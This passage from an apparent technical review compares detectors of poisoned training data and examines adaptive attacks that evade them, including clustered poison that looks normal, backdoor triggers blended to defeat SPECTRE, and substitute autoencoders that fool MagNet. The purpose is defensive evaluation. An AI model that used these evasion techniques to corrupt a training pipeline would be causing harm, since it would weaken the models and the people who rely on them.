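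Chen and colleagues call the critic a "mimic model" because they want it to imitate a target model trained on clean data, but the critic has no access to the target model or its predictions. In practice it is an anomaly detector that measures how well an example and its label fit the enlarged base set.

They tested De-Pois on four attacks, with 20 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, and compared it with defences designed for each attack:

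| Attack and data | F1, 5% trusted | F1, 20% trusted | F1, 30% trusted | Best specialised defence (20% setting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label, CIFAR-10 | 0.851 | 0.923 | 0.956 | 0.939 |
| Poison made by a generative network, CIFAR-10 | 0.678 | 0.703 | 0.722 | 0.718 |
| Label flips, points in two dimensions | 0.930 | 0.954 | 0.958 | 0.911 |
| Altered data for predicting house prices | 0.907 | 0.910 | 0.906 | 0.918 |

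These F1 scores probably overstate how well the detector works. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they count poisoned or clean examples as positives. For the clean-label and house-price attacks, their accuracy, recall and F1 are consistent with each other only if clean examples are the positives. In that case, a detector that removes nothing has a precision of 100/120 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.91. On the house prices, De-Pois had an F1 of 0.910 and an accuracy of 0.838, while removing nothing would have given an accuracy of 0.833.

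On this reading, De-Pois caught only about one in eight of the poisoned house-price examples and about half of the clean-label poison, but it seems to have caught around 80% of the label flips. The figures for the generative attack fit neither reading. These scores can't be compared directly with those of CAE+, for which a high F1 means that the detector found the poison.

The amount of trusted data is also a problem. The default is 20%, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. As the trusted share shrank from 5% to 0.5%, accuracy and F1 fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 on average. Artificial examples can't fully make up for a small base set, because the generator learns only from that set. If none of the trusted 7s has a bar through the stem, the generator is unlikely to produce one, and the critic may classify genuine barred 7s as poison. Performance also fell when Chen and colleagues left whole classes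 out of the base set.

Mixing some poison into De-Pois's trusted data lowered its accuracy and F1 by about 10% on average. Adding more made little difference until poison made up over 20% of the trusted data, after which performance fell quickly. This decline is much more gradual than that of the frequency detector, which a single poisoned image disabled. One reason may be that De-Pois learns general patterns from thousands of examples, so a few bad ones have little effect.

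### Letting small detectors vote

A defender with no trusted examples can compare what several models learn from different parts of the data. Cretu and colleagues (2008) cut the training data into slices, train a small detector on each, and have all the detectors vote on every example. They then remove any example that enough detectors classify as abnormal.

Suppose 10,000 examples arrive over several months, and the defender divides them in order of arrival into 25 slices of 400 and trains a detector on each. An attacker sends 500 poisoned examples in a single burst, and they fall into two neighbouring slices. The detectors for those two slices learn mostly from poison and accept it. The other 23 learn from clean slices and reject it, so the vote is 23 to 2 against the poison. If a single detector were trained on all the data, 5% of its training set would be poison.

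If the attacker instead sends the same 500 examples at a steady rate, each slice contains 20 of them, or 5%, which is the same proportion that the single detector would have learned from. All 25 detectors therefore tend to make the same mistake. The linear autoencoder described earlier absorbed poison at a distance of 4 once the poison made up about 3% of the data, so 25 such detectors would all accept it here. At a distance of 2, absorbing the poison takes about 14%, so all 25 would reject it. The single detector would give the same result at both distances, so the vote makes no difference.

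Voting can reduce the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. To corrupt a single linear autoencoder with poison at a distance of 4, the attacker needs about 320 of the 10,000 examples. To win a vote among 25 detectors, each trained on a slice of 400 examples, the attacker needs to corrupt only 13 detectors, with 13 poisoned examples each. The total is 169, about half as many, provided the attacker can control when each example arrives.

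The defender can respond by requiring fewer votes to remove an example. If five votes are enough, the attacker has to corrupt 21 slices, which takes 273 examples. But this also makes the defender more likely to remove unusual genuine examples, since each small detector has seen few of them.

How the defender slices the data matters as much as the voting rule. Slicing by time keeps a short attack together, and slicing by supplier isolates a single dishonest supplier. Shuffling the examples first would spread a burst of poison over all the slices and remove this protection. But the same slicing can also cause honest data to be rejected. If only one supplier's staff write 7s with a bar, the detectors trained on the other suppliers' data will vote to reject those 7s.

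Training a separate CAE on each round of data in Razmi and Xiong's experiment and having the CAEs vote would probably have added little, because every round contained about the same share of poison. Each CAE would also have had only 110 training images, which is very few.

### Finding a clean subset inside the suspect data

A defender might be able to start a detector without finding all the poison, if software could pick out even 1,000 certainly clean examples to use as a base set. Zeng and colleagues tested five selection methods, and none was precise enough for this. Their own method, Meta-Sift, searches for a split of the data in which a model trained on one part does badly on the other.

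One approach is to search for the split of the data where a model trained on one part has the highest loss on the other. This should separate the poison if it differs from clean data in some consistent way, because a model trained only on clean examples would then have a high loss on it. Suppose a defender has eight correctly labelled images and two with flipped labels, sets two of the ten aside, and trains a classifier on the rest. The total loss on the two set aside might be 0.4 if both are clean, 2.2 if one is flipped, and 6.0 if both are flipped.

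Written out for a dataset of any size, this gives two nested problems. Let B be the part used for training:

- Inner problem: find the model θ*(B) that has the lowest total loss on B.
- Outer problem: choose the B for which θ*(B) has the highest total loss on everything outside B.

Zeng and colleagues also require B to contain at least half the data and the same number of examples from each class. Without a minimum size, the search could pick a B so small that a model trained on it would do badly on the rest of the data, whether or not that data was poisoned.

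Solving this exactly is impossible in practice because there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 examples out of 100, and each would require training a new model. Meta-Sift makes the problem manageable by giving each example a weight v between 0 and 1 instead of putting it entirely in one part. An example with v = 0.8 has a weight of 0.8 in the training loss and 0.2 in the loss that the outer problem maximizes.

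A second, much smaller network sets the weights. It takes an example's current loss and returns v, so Meta-Sift has to adjust only this small network and not 50,000 separate weights. The two networks learn in turn:

1. Train the classifier on all the data for one epoch, with every weight equal to 1.
2. Take a batch of examples and make a trial change to the classifier, using the current weights.
3. See how the trial change affects the outer loss, and adjust the weighting network accordingly.
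4. Go back to the classifier as it was before the trial, and make the real change with the new weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every example has been in one batch.

Stopping after this single pass saves time and leaves most examples with a high weight, which roughly satisfies the requirement that B hold most of the data. Meta-Sift repeats the process, five times on CIFAR-10, and gives each trained pair of networks a version of the data with random crops, rotations, flips and blurring. It then averages each example's weights and keeps the examples with the highest averages in each class, so an example has to look clean in several versions to be selected.

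On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images with no poisoned ones under all 12 attacks tested, each repeated three times. It did the same under nine attacks on each of three ten-class subsets of ImageNet, a large photo collection. The CIFAR-10 selection took about 500 seconds on one graphics processor, far less time than the methods that first had to train a full model.

Meta-Sift's perfect precision on 1,000 images is not fully conclusive, because many of the attacks poisoned only one class, from which it selected 100 images per run. Finding no poisoned images among 300, or three runs' worth, is still compatible with a true poison rate of about 1% in the images selected from that class, which would be enough to disable the frequency detector. But the combined results across many attacks and datasets make a rate that high seem unlikely.

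The selected images also worked as a base set. The backdoor-removal method I-BAU cut the success rate of a standard backdoor attack from 97.4% to 10.7% when it used 1,000 traffic-sign images chosen by Meta-Sift. The rate fell to 12.6% with clean images chosen at random, and only to 96.6% with images drawn at random from the poisoned data. Zeng and colleagues suspect that Meta-Sift's selection did slightly better than random clean images because it favours images that the classifier recognises consistently.

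That preference explains much of Meta-Sift's precision. The method can reject thousands of difficult but genuine images because it needs only a few easy ones. If a defender trained a CAE on the selected images, which nobody appears to have tried, the autoencoder would learn what typical digits look like. But its training data would include few badly written digits, so it might flag those as poison.

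Meta-Sift is more likely to include poisoned images as its selection grows. In a dataset of about 39,000 traffic signs, it could select around 4,000 images before any poison appeared when the attacker had flipped labels. Against the clean-label backdoor Narcissus, its precision fell beyond about 2,000 images. Zeng and colleagues conclude that it can reliably select clean data amounting to about 5% of a dataset, which is too little to train a good target model directly.

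Meta-Sift also needs clean examples to be the majority within each class. If most of the images labelled "dog" are poisoned in the same way, training on the poisoned images and setting the clean ones aside could give the higher loss. An attacker can do this with a small share of the whole dataset. For example, if the dataset has 100 equal classes, 1% of the data can form the majority of one class.

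### Watching the first ten rounds of training

Bopeto, the method in which Masakuna and colleagues track an autoencoder's first ten rounds of training, requires no trusted examples and no selection of clean ones. (The name means "hygiene" in Lingala, a language of the Democratic Republic of the Congo.)

After each round t, Bopeto compares an example x with its rebuilt version x′ using *cosine similarity*, which depends on the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size. An image rebuilt at half its brightness has a similarity of 1, although its reconstruction error might be large. Bopeto then takes the change since the previous round:

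δₜ = cos(x, x′ₜ) − cos(x, x′ₜ₋₁)

An example's score is the standard deviation of these changes. Two invented examples over five rounds show how it works:

| | Similarity after each round | Changes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50, 0.60, 0.69, 0.77, 0.84 | +0.10, +0.09, +0.08, +0.07 | 0.011 |
| Anomaly | 0.50, 0.70, 0.55, 0.78, 0.66 | +0.20, −0.15, +0.23, −0.12 | 0.176 |

The reconstruction of the normal example improves steadily. The reconstruction of the other example alternately improves and worsens, perhaps because the changes that help the network reconstruct most of the data only sometimes help with this example. Bopeto stops after ten rounds because the reconstructions later stabilize and the scores become too similar to be useful.

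An *isolation forest* then identifies the unusual scores. It repeatedly cuts the range of scores at random points and counts how many cuts it takes to separate each score from the others. Bopeto removes the scores that take few cuts, since these lie far from the rest.

Masakuna and colleagues cleaned ten datasets, whose anomalies came mostly from network attacks, fraud, medical recordings and faulty products, and trained eight kinds of anomaly detector on the remaining data. Accuracy improved by 7.3%, in addition to the 11.2% average gain in F1 mentioned earlier. Simple methods gained the most. For example, F1 on heart recordings rose from 0.16 to 0.70 for a method that compares each example with its neighbours.

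Autoencoders gained much less. Their F1 didn't change on five of the ten datasets, and the largest gain was from 0.60 to 0.70, on network traffic. The average gain was between 0.02 and 0.04, depending on which of the paper's two sets of results one uses. A defender who wants to clean the data before training a detector like CAE should expect a smaller gain than the headline figure.

Bopeto can lose up to 10% of the normal data, so it could discard as many as 5,000 examples from a clean dataset of 50,000. An isolation forest requires a rough estimate of the number of anomalies, and uses an internal estimate if nobody supplies one. Masakuna and colleagues think the way the isolation forest sets its threshold may explain why the number of false alarms did not vary with the amount of contamination.

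When contamination exceeded about 23%, Bopeto separated the two groups poorly. This is consistent with how the isolation forest works, because a large group of anomalies with similar scores is no longer sparse. If all the poisoned examples go through the ten rounds in much the same way, an attacker who coordinates them might achieve the same effect with less poison, though it is unclear how much less.

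Bopeto compares each example only with its own reconstruction and uses no labels. An image of a 7 gets the same score whether it is labelled 7 or 1, so a defender would need a second method to detect flipped labels.

### Comparing suspects with a few confirmed poisons

A careful inspection that confirms some examples as clean may also confirm others as poisoned. Methods that use a base set discard the poisoned examples, but *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) keeps them because they show directly what this particular attack looks like. Its standard test on CIFAR-10 uses 22 checked images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones from the class that the attacker altered.

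A classifier trained on 22 images would memorise them, so SAGE does not train on them at all. It first trains a network on a separate collection, CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 other classes. The network learns to turn each image into a list of 256 numbers so that images of the same class end up with a high cosine similarity. Han and colleagues then freeze the network and use it to compare each suspect image i with every checked image j:

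P(i) = Σⱼ e^(λ·sᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ e^(λ·sᵢⱼ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of the two images, and gⱼ is 1 if the checked image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. P is therefore the share of the weight that falls on the confirmed poisons. λ, which the network learns during training, determines how much more weight the closest images get. SAGE removes an image if P is at least 0.5.

Suppose λ is 13 and a suspect frog has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned images, 0.7 to the two clean frogs and 0.1 to the 18 other clean images. Each poisoned image then gets a weight of about 120,600, each clean frog about 9,000 and each of the others about 4. P is 0.93, and SAGE removes the frog. If its similarity to the poisoned images were also 0.7, P would be almost exactly 0.5. So the decision depends mostly on whether an image looks more like the confirmed poison than like the clean examples of its own class.

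(The result depends on λ. Han and colleagues report values of about 13 and about 3.5 for what appears to be the same configuration. At 3.5 the 18 unrelated images carry much more weight, P falls to 0.49, and the first frog stays in the data.)

This is also why the clean examples have to cover every class. When Han and colleagues picked them at random, SAGE needed about five confirmed poisons to find as much of the poison as it had with two, and it removed 1,500–2,200 clean images instead of about 200. Twenty random picks from ten classes have a 12% chance of including none from the attacked class. The only labelled examples that the genuine images in that class could resemble would then be the two poisoned ones.

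Han and colleagues tested three clean-label attacks at three strengths, with 500 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000. In every setting, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average. It removed between 769 and 995 images, less than 2% of the data, though between a third and a half of the removed images were clean. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials.

### What the comparison with other filters shows

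The widest gap between SAGE and the alternatives was in how much data they discarded. These are the results for *gradient matching* at medium strength, an attack that makes the poison push the target model's weights in the same direction as the attacker's chosen mistake would:

| Filter | Images removed | Poison among them (of 500) | Attack success rate | Target model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
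| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift, reversed | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |

EPIC removed more than 20 times as many images as SAGE for the same attack success rate. Only 60 of the 20,174 images it removed were poisoned, whereas removing that many at random would have caught about 200 of the 500 poisoned images.

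*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022), which introduced EPIC, offers an explanation. It found that the smallest group of poisoned images that makes a gradient matching attack work was only 8% of the poison, or about 40 images out of 500. The attacker can make only small changes to each image, and most starting images cannot produce a gradient close enough to the one the attacker needs.

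The 40 effective images each approach that gradient from a different starting point, so they end up far from their own class and from one another. EPIC therefore repeatedly groups the examples of each class by their gradients during training and drops those that end up alone. It keeps the ineffective poison because those images form larger groups.

Counting the poison each method found therefore underrates both EPIC and Deep k-NN, which removes images whose label differs from that of most of their neighbours. Deep k-NN caught only 39 poisoned images, but the attack's success rate fell to 10%. However, Yang and colleagues found that around 90% of the poison was effective when the defender retrains only the last layer of an existing network, so in that case a filter must find most of it.

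EPIC's main drawback is that it discards 40% of the training set. The target model's accuracy was two percentage points lower than with SAGE, a smaller difference than one might expect after removing so many images.

Deep k-NN removed only 225 of the 50,000 images, yet accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.1%. Removing so few images is very unlikely to cause that drop, so the training runs with and without a filter probably differed in some other way. The comparison between filters may still be sound, but it is unclear how much filtering itself lowers accuracy relative to no defence.

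Each attack success rate also comes from 20 trials. A rate of 5% means the attack worked once, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. The table doesn't show a distinguishable difference between SAGE and Deep k-NN on this measure, but SAGE is clearly better than no filter.

Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift as a filter, which its designers did not intend, by removing the 1,000 images it ranked least likely to be clean. Those included at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images in any CIFAR-10 test. Meta-Sift's ranking only needs to be accurate at the top, and the bottom can contain many difficult genuine images along with the poison. The result shows that a defender should not use Meta-Sift as a filter, but provides little evidence of how well it selects a base set.

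SAGE had an advantage over the other methods in the table because Han and colleagues gave it two confirmed poisons, which also revealed the class that the attacker had altered. The other methods had no confirmed examples, poisoned or clean. The comparison did not include De-Pois, which would have used a base set, or any detector based on an autoencoder.

### Where a few examples are not enough

SAGE did less well against four clean-label backdoor attacks. The attacker altered 10% of one class, again 500 images, and the attack success rates below are averages over ten runs:

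| Backdoor attack | No filter | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% |

The three "Wicked" attacks choose which images to alter, because some contribute more to a backdoor than others. After filtering, the trigger still worked on a quarter to nearly half of the test images. One competing filter, FLARE, brought all four rates down to about 10% or less, but the target model's accuracy fell to around 50%, while it stayed above 92% with SAGE.

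Results were also weaker on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 photographs in 200 classes. SAGE found 126 of 250 poisoned images and removed 61 clean ones. The attack's success rate fell from six of 20 trials to two of 20. Two clean examples for each of the 200 classes would require 400 checked images, so the method becomes less appealing as the number of classes grows.

Finding the two confirmed poisons may be the hardest part. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 1% of the images were poisoned, so an expert who never makes a mistake would have to check about 200 images to find two. An expert with the error rates of the professional labellers in the study by Zeng and colleagues would have to check about 1,400 and would wrongly flag roughly 130 clean images.

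SAGE therefore depends on slower, more reliable inspection, such as a forensic investigation after an incident. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if one of the 20 "clean" images is poisoned. In the worked example, moving one of the two confirmed poisons into the clean group would cut P from 0.93 to 0.47, and the poisoned frog would stay in the training data.

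## Does detection hold when the attacker plans for the detector?

An attacker who knows about the detector must make each poisoned example score as normal while ensuring that the poison as a whole still harms the target model. A detector is useful if little poison can both pass it and do harm. In published tests, simple detectors limited the damage well on some datasets and badly on others. Nobody appears to have run this kind of test on CAE+.

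### The price of looking normal

Suppose the target model only has to estimate an average, and the 100 clean examples average 0. Without a filter, an attacker can add three examples at 50, which moves the average to 150/103, or about 1.46. If a filter removes anything more than 5 from the true average, the three examples can be at most 5, and they move the average only to about 0.15. With this filter, the attacker needs 42 poisoned examples to move the average to 1.46.

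The filter removes none of those 42, so its recall and F1 score are both zero, yet it forces the attacker to use 14 times as much poison. When an attacker plans for the detector, damage to the target model is a better measure of the filter than the share of poison caught.

Koh and colleagues saw the same effect on images. With 1% poison, an attacker who planned for their filters raised the error on photographs of dogs and fish from about 1% to 5%. One of those filters, the slab rule, checks an example's position along the line between the two class averages. Without it, the error would have reached 8%. On handwritten 1s and 7s, the attack raised the error to 4% without the slab rule and had hardly any effect with it.

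### Five filters and an attacker who knows them

Koh and colleagues gave the attacker nearly every advantage. The attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and how the defender trains the target model, a linear SVM. Real attackers usually know less, but a defence that holds up under these conditions should also hold up against them. The attacker does not know which of five filters the defender will use, so the poison has to get past all of them:

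| Filter | An example looks suspicious if |
|---|---|
| Distance | it lies far from its class average |
| Slab | it lies far from its class average along the line between the two averages |
| Loss | a classifier trained on all the suspect data fits it badly |
| SVD (singular value decomposition) | much of it lies outside the main directions in the data |
| Nearest neighbours | its fifth-nearest neighbour is far away |

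The attacker could add three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, and each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. Koh and colleagues ran the filters one at a time and judged each attack by the filter that held up best against it. The table shows the strongest attack they ran on each dataset:

| Data | Clean training examples | Features | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison, after filtering |
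|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Little change |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron emails (spam or not) | 4,137 | 5,116 | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews (positive or negative) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 12% | 29% |

On Enron, 3% poisoning means about 124 poisoned emails. Each filter discarded about 210 emails, but too few of those were poisoned to prevent the damage.

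The poison got past the filters in two ways. The loss, SVD and nearest-neighbour filters are sensitive to small groups of examples, so poison placed close together can make itself look normal, as described earlier. The distance and slab filters are less sensitive, because 3% poison can't move a class average far. For these, the attacker looked for the most harmful examples that the filters would still let through.

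The loss filter scores each example with a classifier that has already learned from the poison, so a successful attack lowers the poison's own loss, but the attacker has to plan for the filter. When the defender used the loss filter on Enron, an older attack designed without it in mind raised the error only to 10.0%, while an improved version that accounted for it raised the error to 23.7%. None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters.

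Adding 3% poison can raise an SVM's error by 21 percentage points because the SVM minimises a loss with no upper limit, so a few examples with very large losses can outweigh many clean ones. If training directly minimised the number of mistakes, the poison could add only about 3 points of error on the training data, because getting more than three clean examples wrong to fit three poisoned ones would increase the total number of mistakes. Koh and colleagues suggest trying losses that do have a limit, but these make training harder and might give the attacker a new way to interfere with it.

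Attackers who control only the labels seem much less dangerous here. Koh and colleagues also tried a label-flipping attack, which was far less effective against the filters than the attacks that changed the features.

### Why this is a warning about CAE+

Two of the five filters are linear counterparts of the two parts of CAE+. The SVD filter works almost the same way as the linear autoencoder described earlier, so its score is effectively a reconstruction error. The loss filter, like the CAE, scores examples with a classifier trained on the suspect data.

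Neither the SVD filter nor the loss filter did much to stop the attacks. Koh and colleagues found that having to account for the SVD filter did not reduce the damage an attacker could do. In tests of one attack on the Enron dataset, the loss filter reduced the final error by a few percentage points.

This does not prove that an informed attacker would defeat CAE+, because its networks are not linear and what they learn depends partly on a random starting point. An attacker can calculate the single best solution for a linear SVM but has to guess what a neural network will learn. Koh and colleagues point out that poison designed for a network with one random starting point might fail with another.

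CAE+ also adds its two errors together, while Koh and colleagues tested the filters separately. A data point that looks only slightly odd in two ways might pass two separate filters but fail a combined one. With the cut-off of about 0.21 from the earlier invented example, a data point with a reconstruction error of 0.25 and a loss of 0.30 would score 0.66 × 0.25 + 0.34 × 0.30 = 0.267, so CAE+ would remove it.

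Razmi and Xiong's target models, however, were SVMs, the type that these attacks harmed. Several tests used pairs of handwritten digits, and even simple filters protected the 1s and 7s from an informed attacker. An adaptive test on digits alone could therefore make CAE+ look better than it is.

Two digits are not always an easy case, though. Razmi and Xiong trained each SVM on about 100 images of 784 pixels, whereas Koh and colleagues used 13,007 images. Koh and colleagues suspect that data with many features are easier to attack, and training sets as small as Razmi and Xiong's might make this worse. With all ten digits, 3% poison raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7% even after the loss filter.

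### Would a better model of clean data help?

Koh and colleagues doubt that better models of the clean data are enough to stop poisoning, because for some ordinary kinds of data, even a perfect model could not stop an attacker from shifting simple statistics such as the average. CAE+ may therefore not be safer than the simple filters, even though its networks can learn in more detail what clean images look like.

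In data with 10,000 independent features, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a typical clean example lies about √10,000 = 100 from the average, because small deviations in all the features add up. A poisoned example in which every feature equals 1 has no unusual individual feature, and it also lies exactly 100 from the average. For data like these, all examples at the same distance are equally probable, so a perfect model of the clean data would assign the poison about the same likelihood as a typical clean example.

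Three such examples for every 100 clean ones move the average by 300/103, or about 2.9, in a direction where the clean data have a standard deviation of 1. With a single feature, the same poison would move it by 0.03.

A detector could easily catch this poison by checking that one direction, but only if the defender knew which direction to check. A linear autoencoder trained on the contaminated data would instead learn that direction, as in the earlier example, and reconstruct the poison almost perfectly.

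Some statistical methods treat unusual variation as a sign of poison. Koh and colleagues think the best goal is a defence with a mathematical guarantee, but such guarantees depend on assumptions about the clean data.

### How De-Pois and MagNet failed

Attackers have also fooled two detectors built from neural networks, although both studies attacked detectors that had already finished training.

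Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq (2022), in *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense*, tested De-Pois, a detector that uses a critic trained on an enlarged set of trusted examples. They altered images of handwritten digits to fool both the critic and a classifier behind it. De-Pois was counted as correct on an image if the critic rejected it or the classifier still recognised the digit.

| What the attacker could see | Accuracy, attack on the classifier only | Accuracy, attack on both |
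|---|---|---|
| The weights of both networks | 35.6% | 20.8% |
| Only their outputs | 33.8% | 27.1% |

Accuracy was 100% before the attack. Most of the drop occurred even when the attacker ignored the critic, so planning for the critic made only a modest difference. Keeping the weights secret gave little protection (second row), because the attacker could train copies of both networks from their outputs.

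The changes to the images were probably large. Anani and colleagues put the smallest effective change at 0.7 per pixel and warn that larger changes could disfigure the digits. If their pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.7 would turn a black pixel light grey. They report accuracies of roughly 30% and 40% at 0.7, so the lower figures in the table may come from larger changes.

The study also did not show poisoning in the sense used here, because Anani and colleagues never retrained a target model on the altered images. An image that fools a finished classifier may do little harm as a training example, and training on altered images with their correct labels is a common way to make classifiers harder to fool. The results show that an attacker can get images past the critic, but not that those images would damage a model trained on them.

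MagNet checks test images, so it makes sense to attack it after it has been trained. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner assumed that the attacker knew the classifier and knew that MagNet protected it, but did not know the weights of MagNet's autoencoders. They trained their own autoencoders and looked for images that fooled them. The same images got past the real MagNet 99% of the time on handwritten digits and 100% on CIFAR-10.

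MagNet forced the attacker to alter the images more. The average change was 37% larger on the digits and 50% larger on CIFAR-10 than without MagNet, but still small enough that the attacker was hardly worse off.

### Backdoor poison that blends in

Activation clustering and similar detectors assume that images with a backdoor trigger form a separate group in a network's internal representations. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) presents two attacks designed to prevent this separation.

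Ordinary backdoor poison separates from clean data in the network's representations because the network learns to answer "dog" whenever the trigger is present and ignore the rest of the image. Qi and colleagues therefore left the correct labels on some images that carried the trigger. This shortcut gives wrong answers for those images, so the network has to use the trigger together with the rest of the image. The representations of poisoned images end up closer to those of clean ones.

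The test used CIFAR-10, with 150 wrongly labelled images (0.3% of the training set) and four detectors. SPECTRE, the strongest of the four, had removed at least 96% of the poison from each of six earlier attacks. It removed 6.9% of the poison from one of the new attacks and none from the other. After filtering and retraining, the new attacks succeeded 69.0% and 94.8% of the time, compared with less than 8% for the earlier ones.

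Blending in made the first attack weaker. Qi and colleagues kept the 150 wrongly labelled images and varied the number of additional trigger images with correct labels:

| Extra images with correct labels | Attack success rate, no filter | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Attack success rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
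| 300 | 65.6% | 0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

(The removal rates count only the wrongly labelled images. Each figure is an average of three runs, which leaves some noise. In the last row, for example, the attack did better after a filter that had removed none of those images.)

An attacker facing no filter does best with no extra images, but that attack succeeds only 9% of the time against SPECTRE. Adding extra images works much better against the filter, even though it lowers the success rate when there is no filter. SPECTRE still reduces the attacker's best success rate, but not nearly enough to make the target model safe.

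The new attacks became much easier to detect when they used 1,000 wrongly labelled images instead of 150, because the trigger was then common enough for the network to learn it strongly again. Even with 150, a boundary fitted with knowledge of which images were poisoned still showed some difference between poisoned and clean images. A better detector might find part of that difference, but it would have to do so without knowing which images were poisoned.

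### Can the defender keep the attacker guessing?

Defenders gain some protection by keeping their training method secret. Koh and colleagues tested attacks on Enron in which the attacker was wrong about how the defender trains the model. In one test the defender used a different loss function from the one the attacker expected, and in another the defender went through the data only once instead of finding the exact best solution. The attacks remained effective against four of the five filters, but the loss filter now prevented much of the damage.

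This is mildly encouraging for CAE+, which also uses a classification loss and stops training before reaching the best fit. But Koh and colleagues point out that an attacker can prepare for this by choosing poison with an even lower loss. Razmi and Xiong have published their code and settings, so a defender who uses them unchanged can keep little secret from an attacker beyond the data and the random starting point.

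Koh and colleagues found that stronger *regularisation* generally raised the error when the distance filter was in place. Regularisation is a penalty during training that limits how strongly a model reacts to any single example, so more of it might be expected to weaken the poison. Instead, it made the clean and poisoned examples harder to fit together, and the model did worse on clean data.

Choosing a detector at random has a similar weakness to keeping it secret. MagNet proposed training several autoencoders and picking one at random to rebuild the images, so that an attacker could not prepare for a particular one. Carlini and Wagner got around this by training their own autoencoders and finding images that fooled many of them at once. Networks trained for the same task on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so training from a different random starting point may not change the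 detector enough to stop this attack.

Unlike Carlini and Wagner, an attacker who poisons training data has to submit the poison before the detector exists, and the poison will change what the detector learns. The attacker can train substitute detectors on similar data, but an error in predicting how the real one will behave could expose all the poison at once.

A third option is to learn the detector's representation from other data, as SAGE does. Han and colleagues argue that the poison can't influence SAGE's network because the network learns to compare images using a separate collection. The defender also chooses the checked examples after the attack, so the attacker can't know which images SAGE will compare the poison with.

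Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against an attacker who plans for it, and they make no claim about an attacker who knows the checked examples. The separate collection, CIFAR-100, is public, so an attacker could probably train a similar network, much as Carlini and Wagner trained their own autoencoders. Han and colleagues also describe an attack that neither safeguard would block. If the poisoned images differ enough from one another, the defender can learn little about the rest from the two already confirmed. Each image might then do less harm, but nobody has measured how much less.

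Finally, a defender can rely on poison doing less damage when it has to look normal. Yang and colleagues provide some support for this, finding that only a small share of gradient matching poison was effective when a network trained from scratch. But the effective poison did not have the highest losses, which is a problem for detectors that rely on classification loss. When Yang and colleagues dropped the examples with the highest loss during training, they lost more clean data and still failed to remove the effective poison. That attack was limited to small pixel changes and was not designed to avoid a loss filter.

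### What a fair test of CAE+ would measure

Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone who proposes a defence should first attack it with full knowledge of how it works. If the defence depends on keeping its weights secret, the attacker should at least use a copy of it. For CAE+, a test could run as follows:

1. State what the attacker knows. One version of the attacker could know everything except the random starting points, and another could know only the method and have similar data.
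2. Design the poison to harm the target model while keeping its CAE+ score low, and add it to the data from which CAE+ learns.
3. Train the CAE and the RAE and fit the two curves from scratch, with several different random starting points.
4. Filter the data, train the target model on what remains, and measure its accuracy on clean test data.
5. Repeat with different amounts of poison, and with simpler filters that each face an attack planned for them.

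The De-Pois study left out step 4. Step 3 matters because poison optimised against a finished CAE+ might fail, or work better than expected, once CAE+ has trained on it.

The last step shows whether CAE+ is worth its extra complexity. Suppose a test gave these invented accuracies:

| Training data | No filter | Distance filter | CAE+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Attack that ignores the filter | 60% | 85% | 98% |
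| Attack planned for the filter | 60% | 80% | 84% |

In the second row, which resembles the kind of comparison Razmi and Xiong made, CAE+ leads by 13 points. Its lead shrinks to 4 points in the last row, where the attacker plans ahead, but both filters are still much better than no filter.

The test should also use CAE+ to filter both its own training data and new data, since memorised poison would get past it only in the training data. It should include harder data than pairs of digits, and problems with more than two classes. Results at several contamination rates would show how much poison an attacker needs to cause a given loss of accuracy, which is more useful to a defender than a result at 10% alone.

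A detector may appear to work only because the attack used to test it was weak. On handwritten 1s and 7s with 30% poison, one of Koh and colleagues' attacks raised the error by only 1.1 percentage points. A version of the same attack that accounted for how the poison changes the filter raised the error by 7.5 points. The attack by Steinhardt and colleagues described earlier had already raised the error on the same data to 40%. Someone who had tried only the first attack would have concluded that the filters worked. If CAE+ survives an attack, the testers should therefore check that the same method can defeat simpler filters, and try several other attacks before concluding that the detector works.

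## Does the approach carry over to backdoors, larger models and other kinds of data?

Razmi and Xiong tested CAE+ on small images in two classes, with poison meant to lower overall accuracy. A backdoor trigger can be much harder to notice than that poison, and poisoned examples can make up a far smaller share of a large dataset than the 10% they usually added. Text has no pixels for an autoencoder to reconstruct, and it often has no labels.

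### Why a small trigger hardly changes the average

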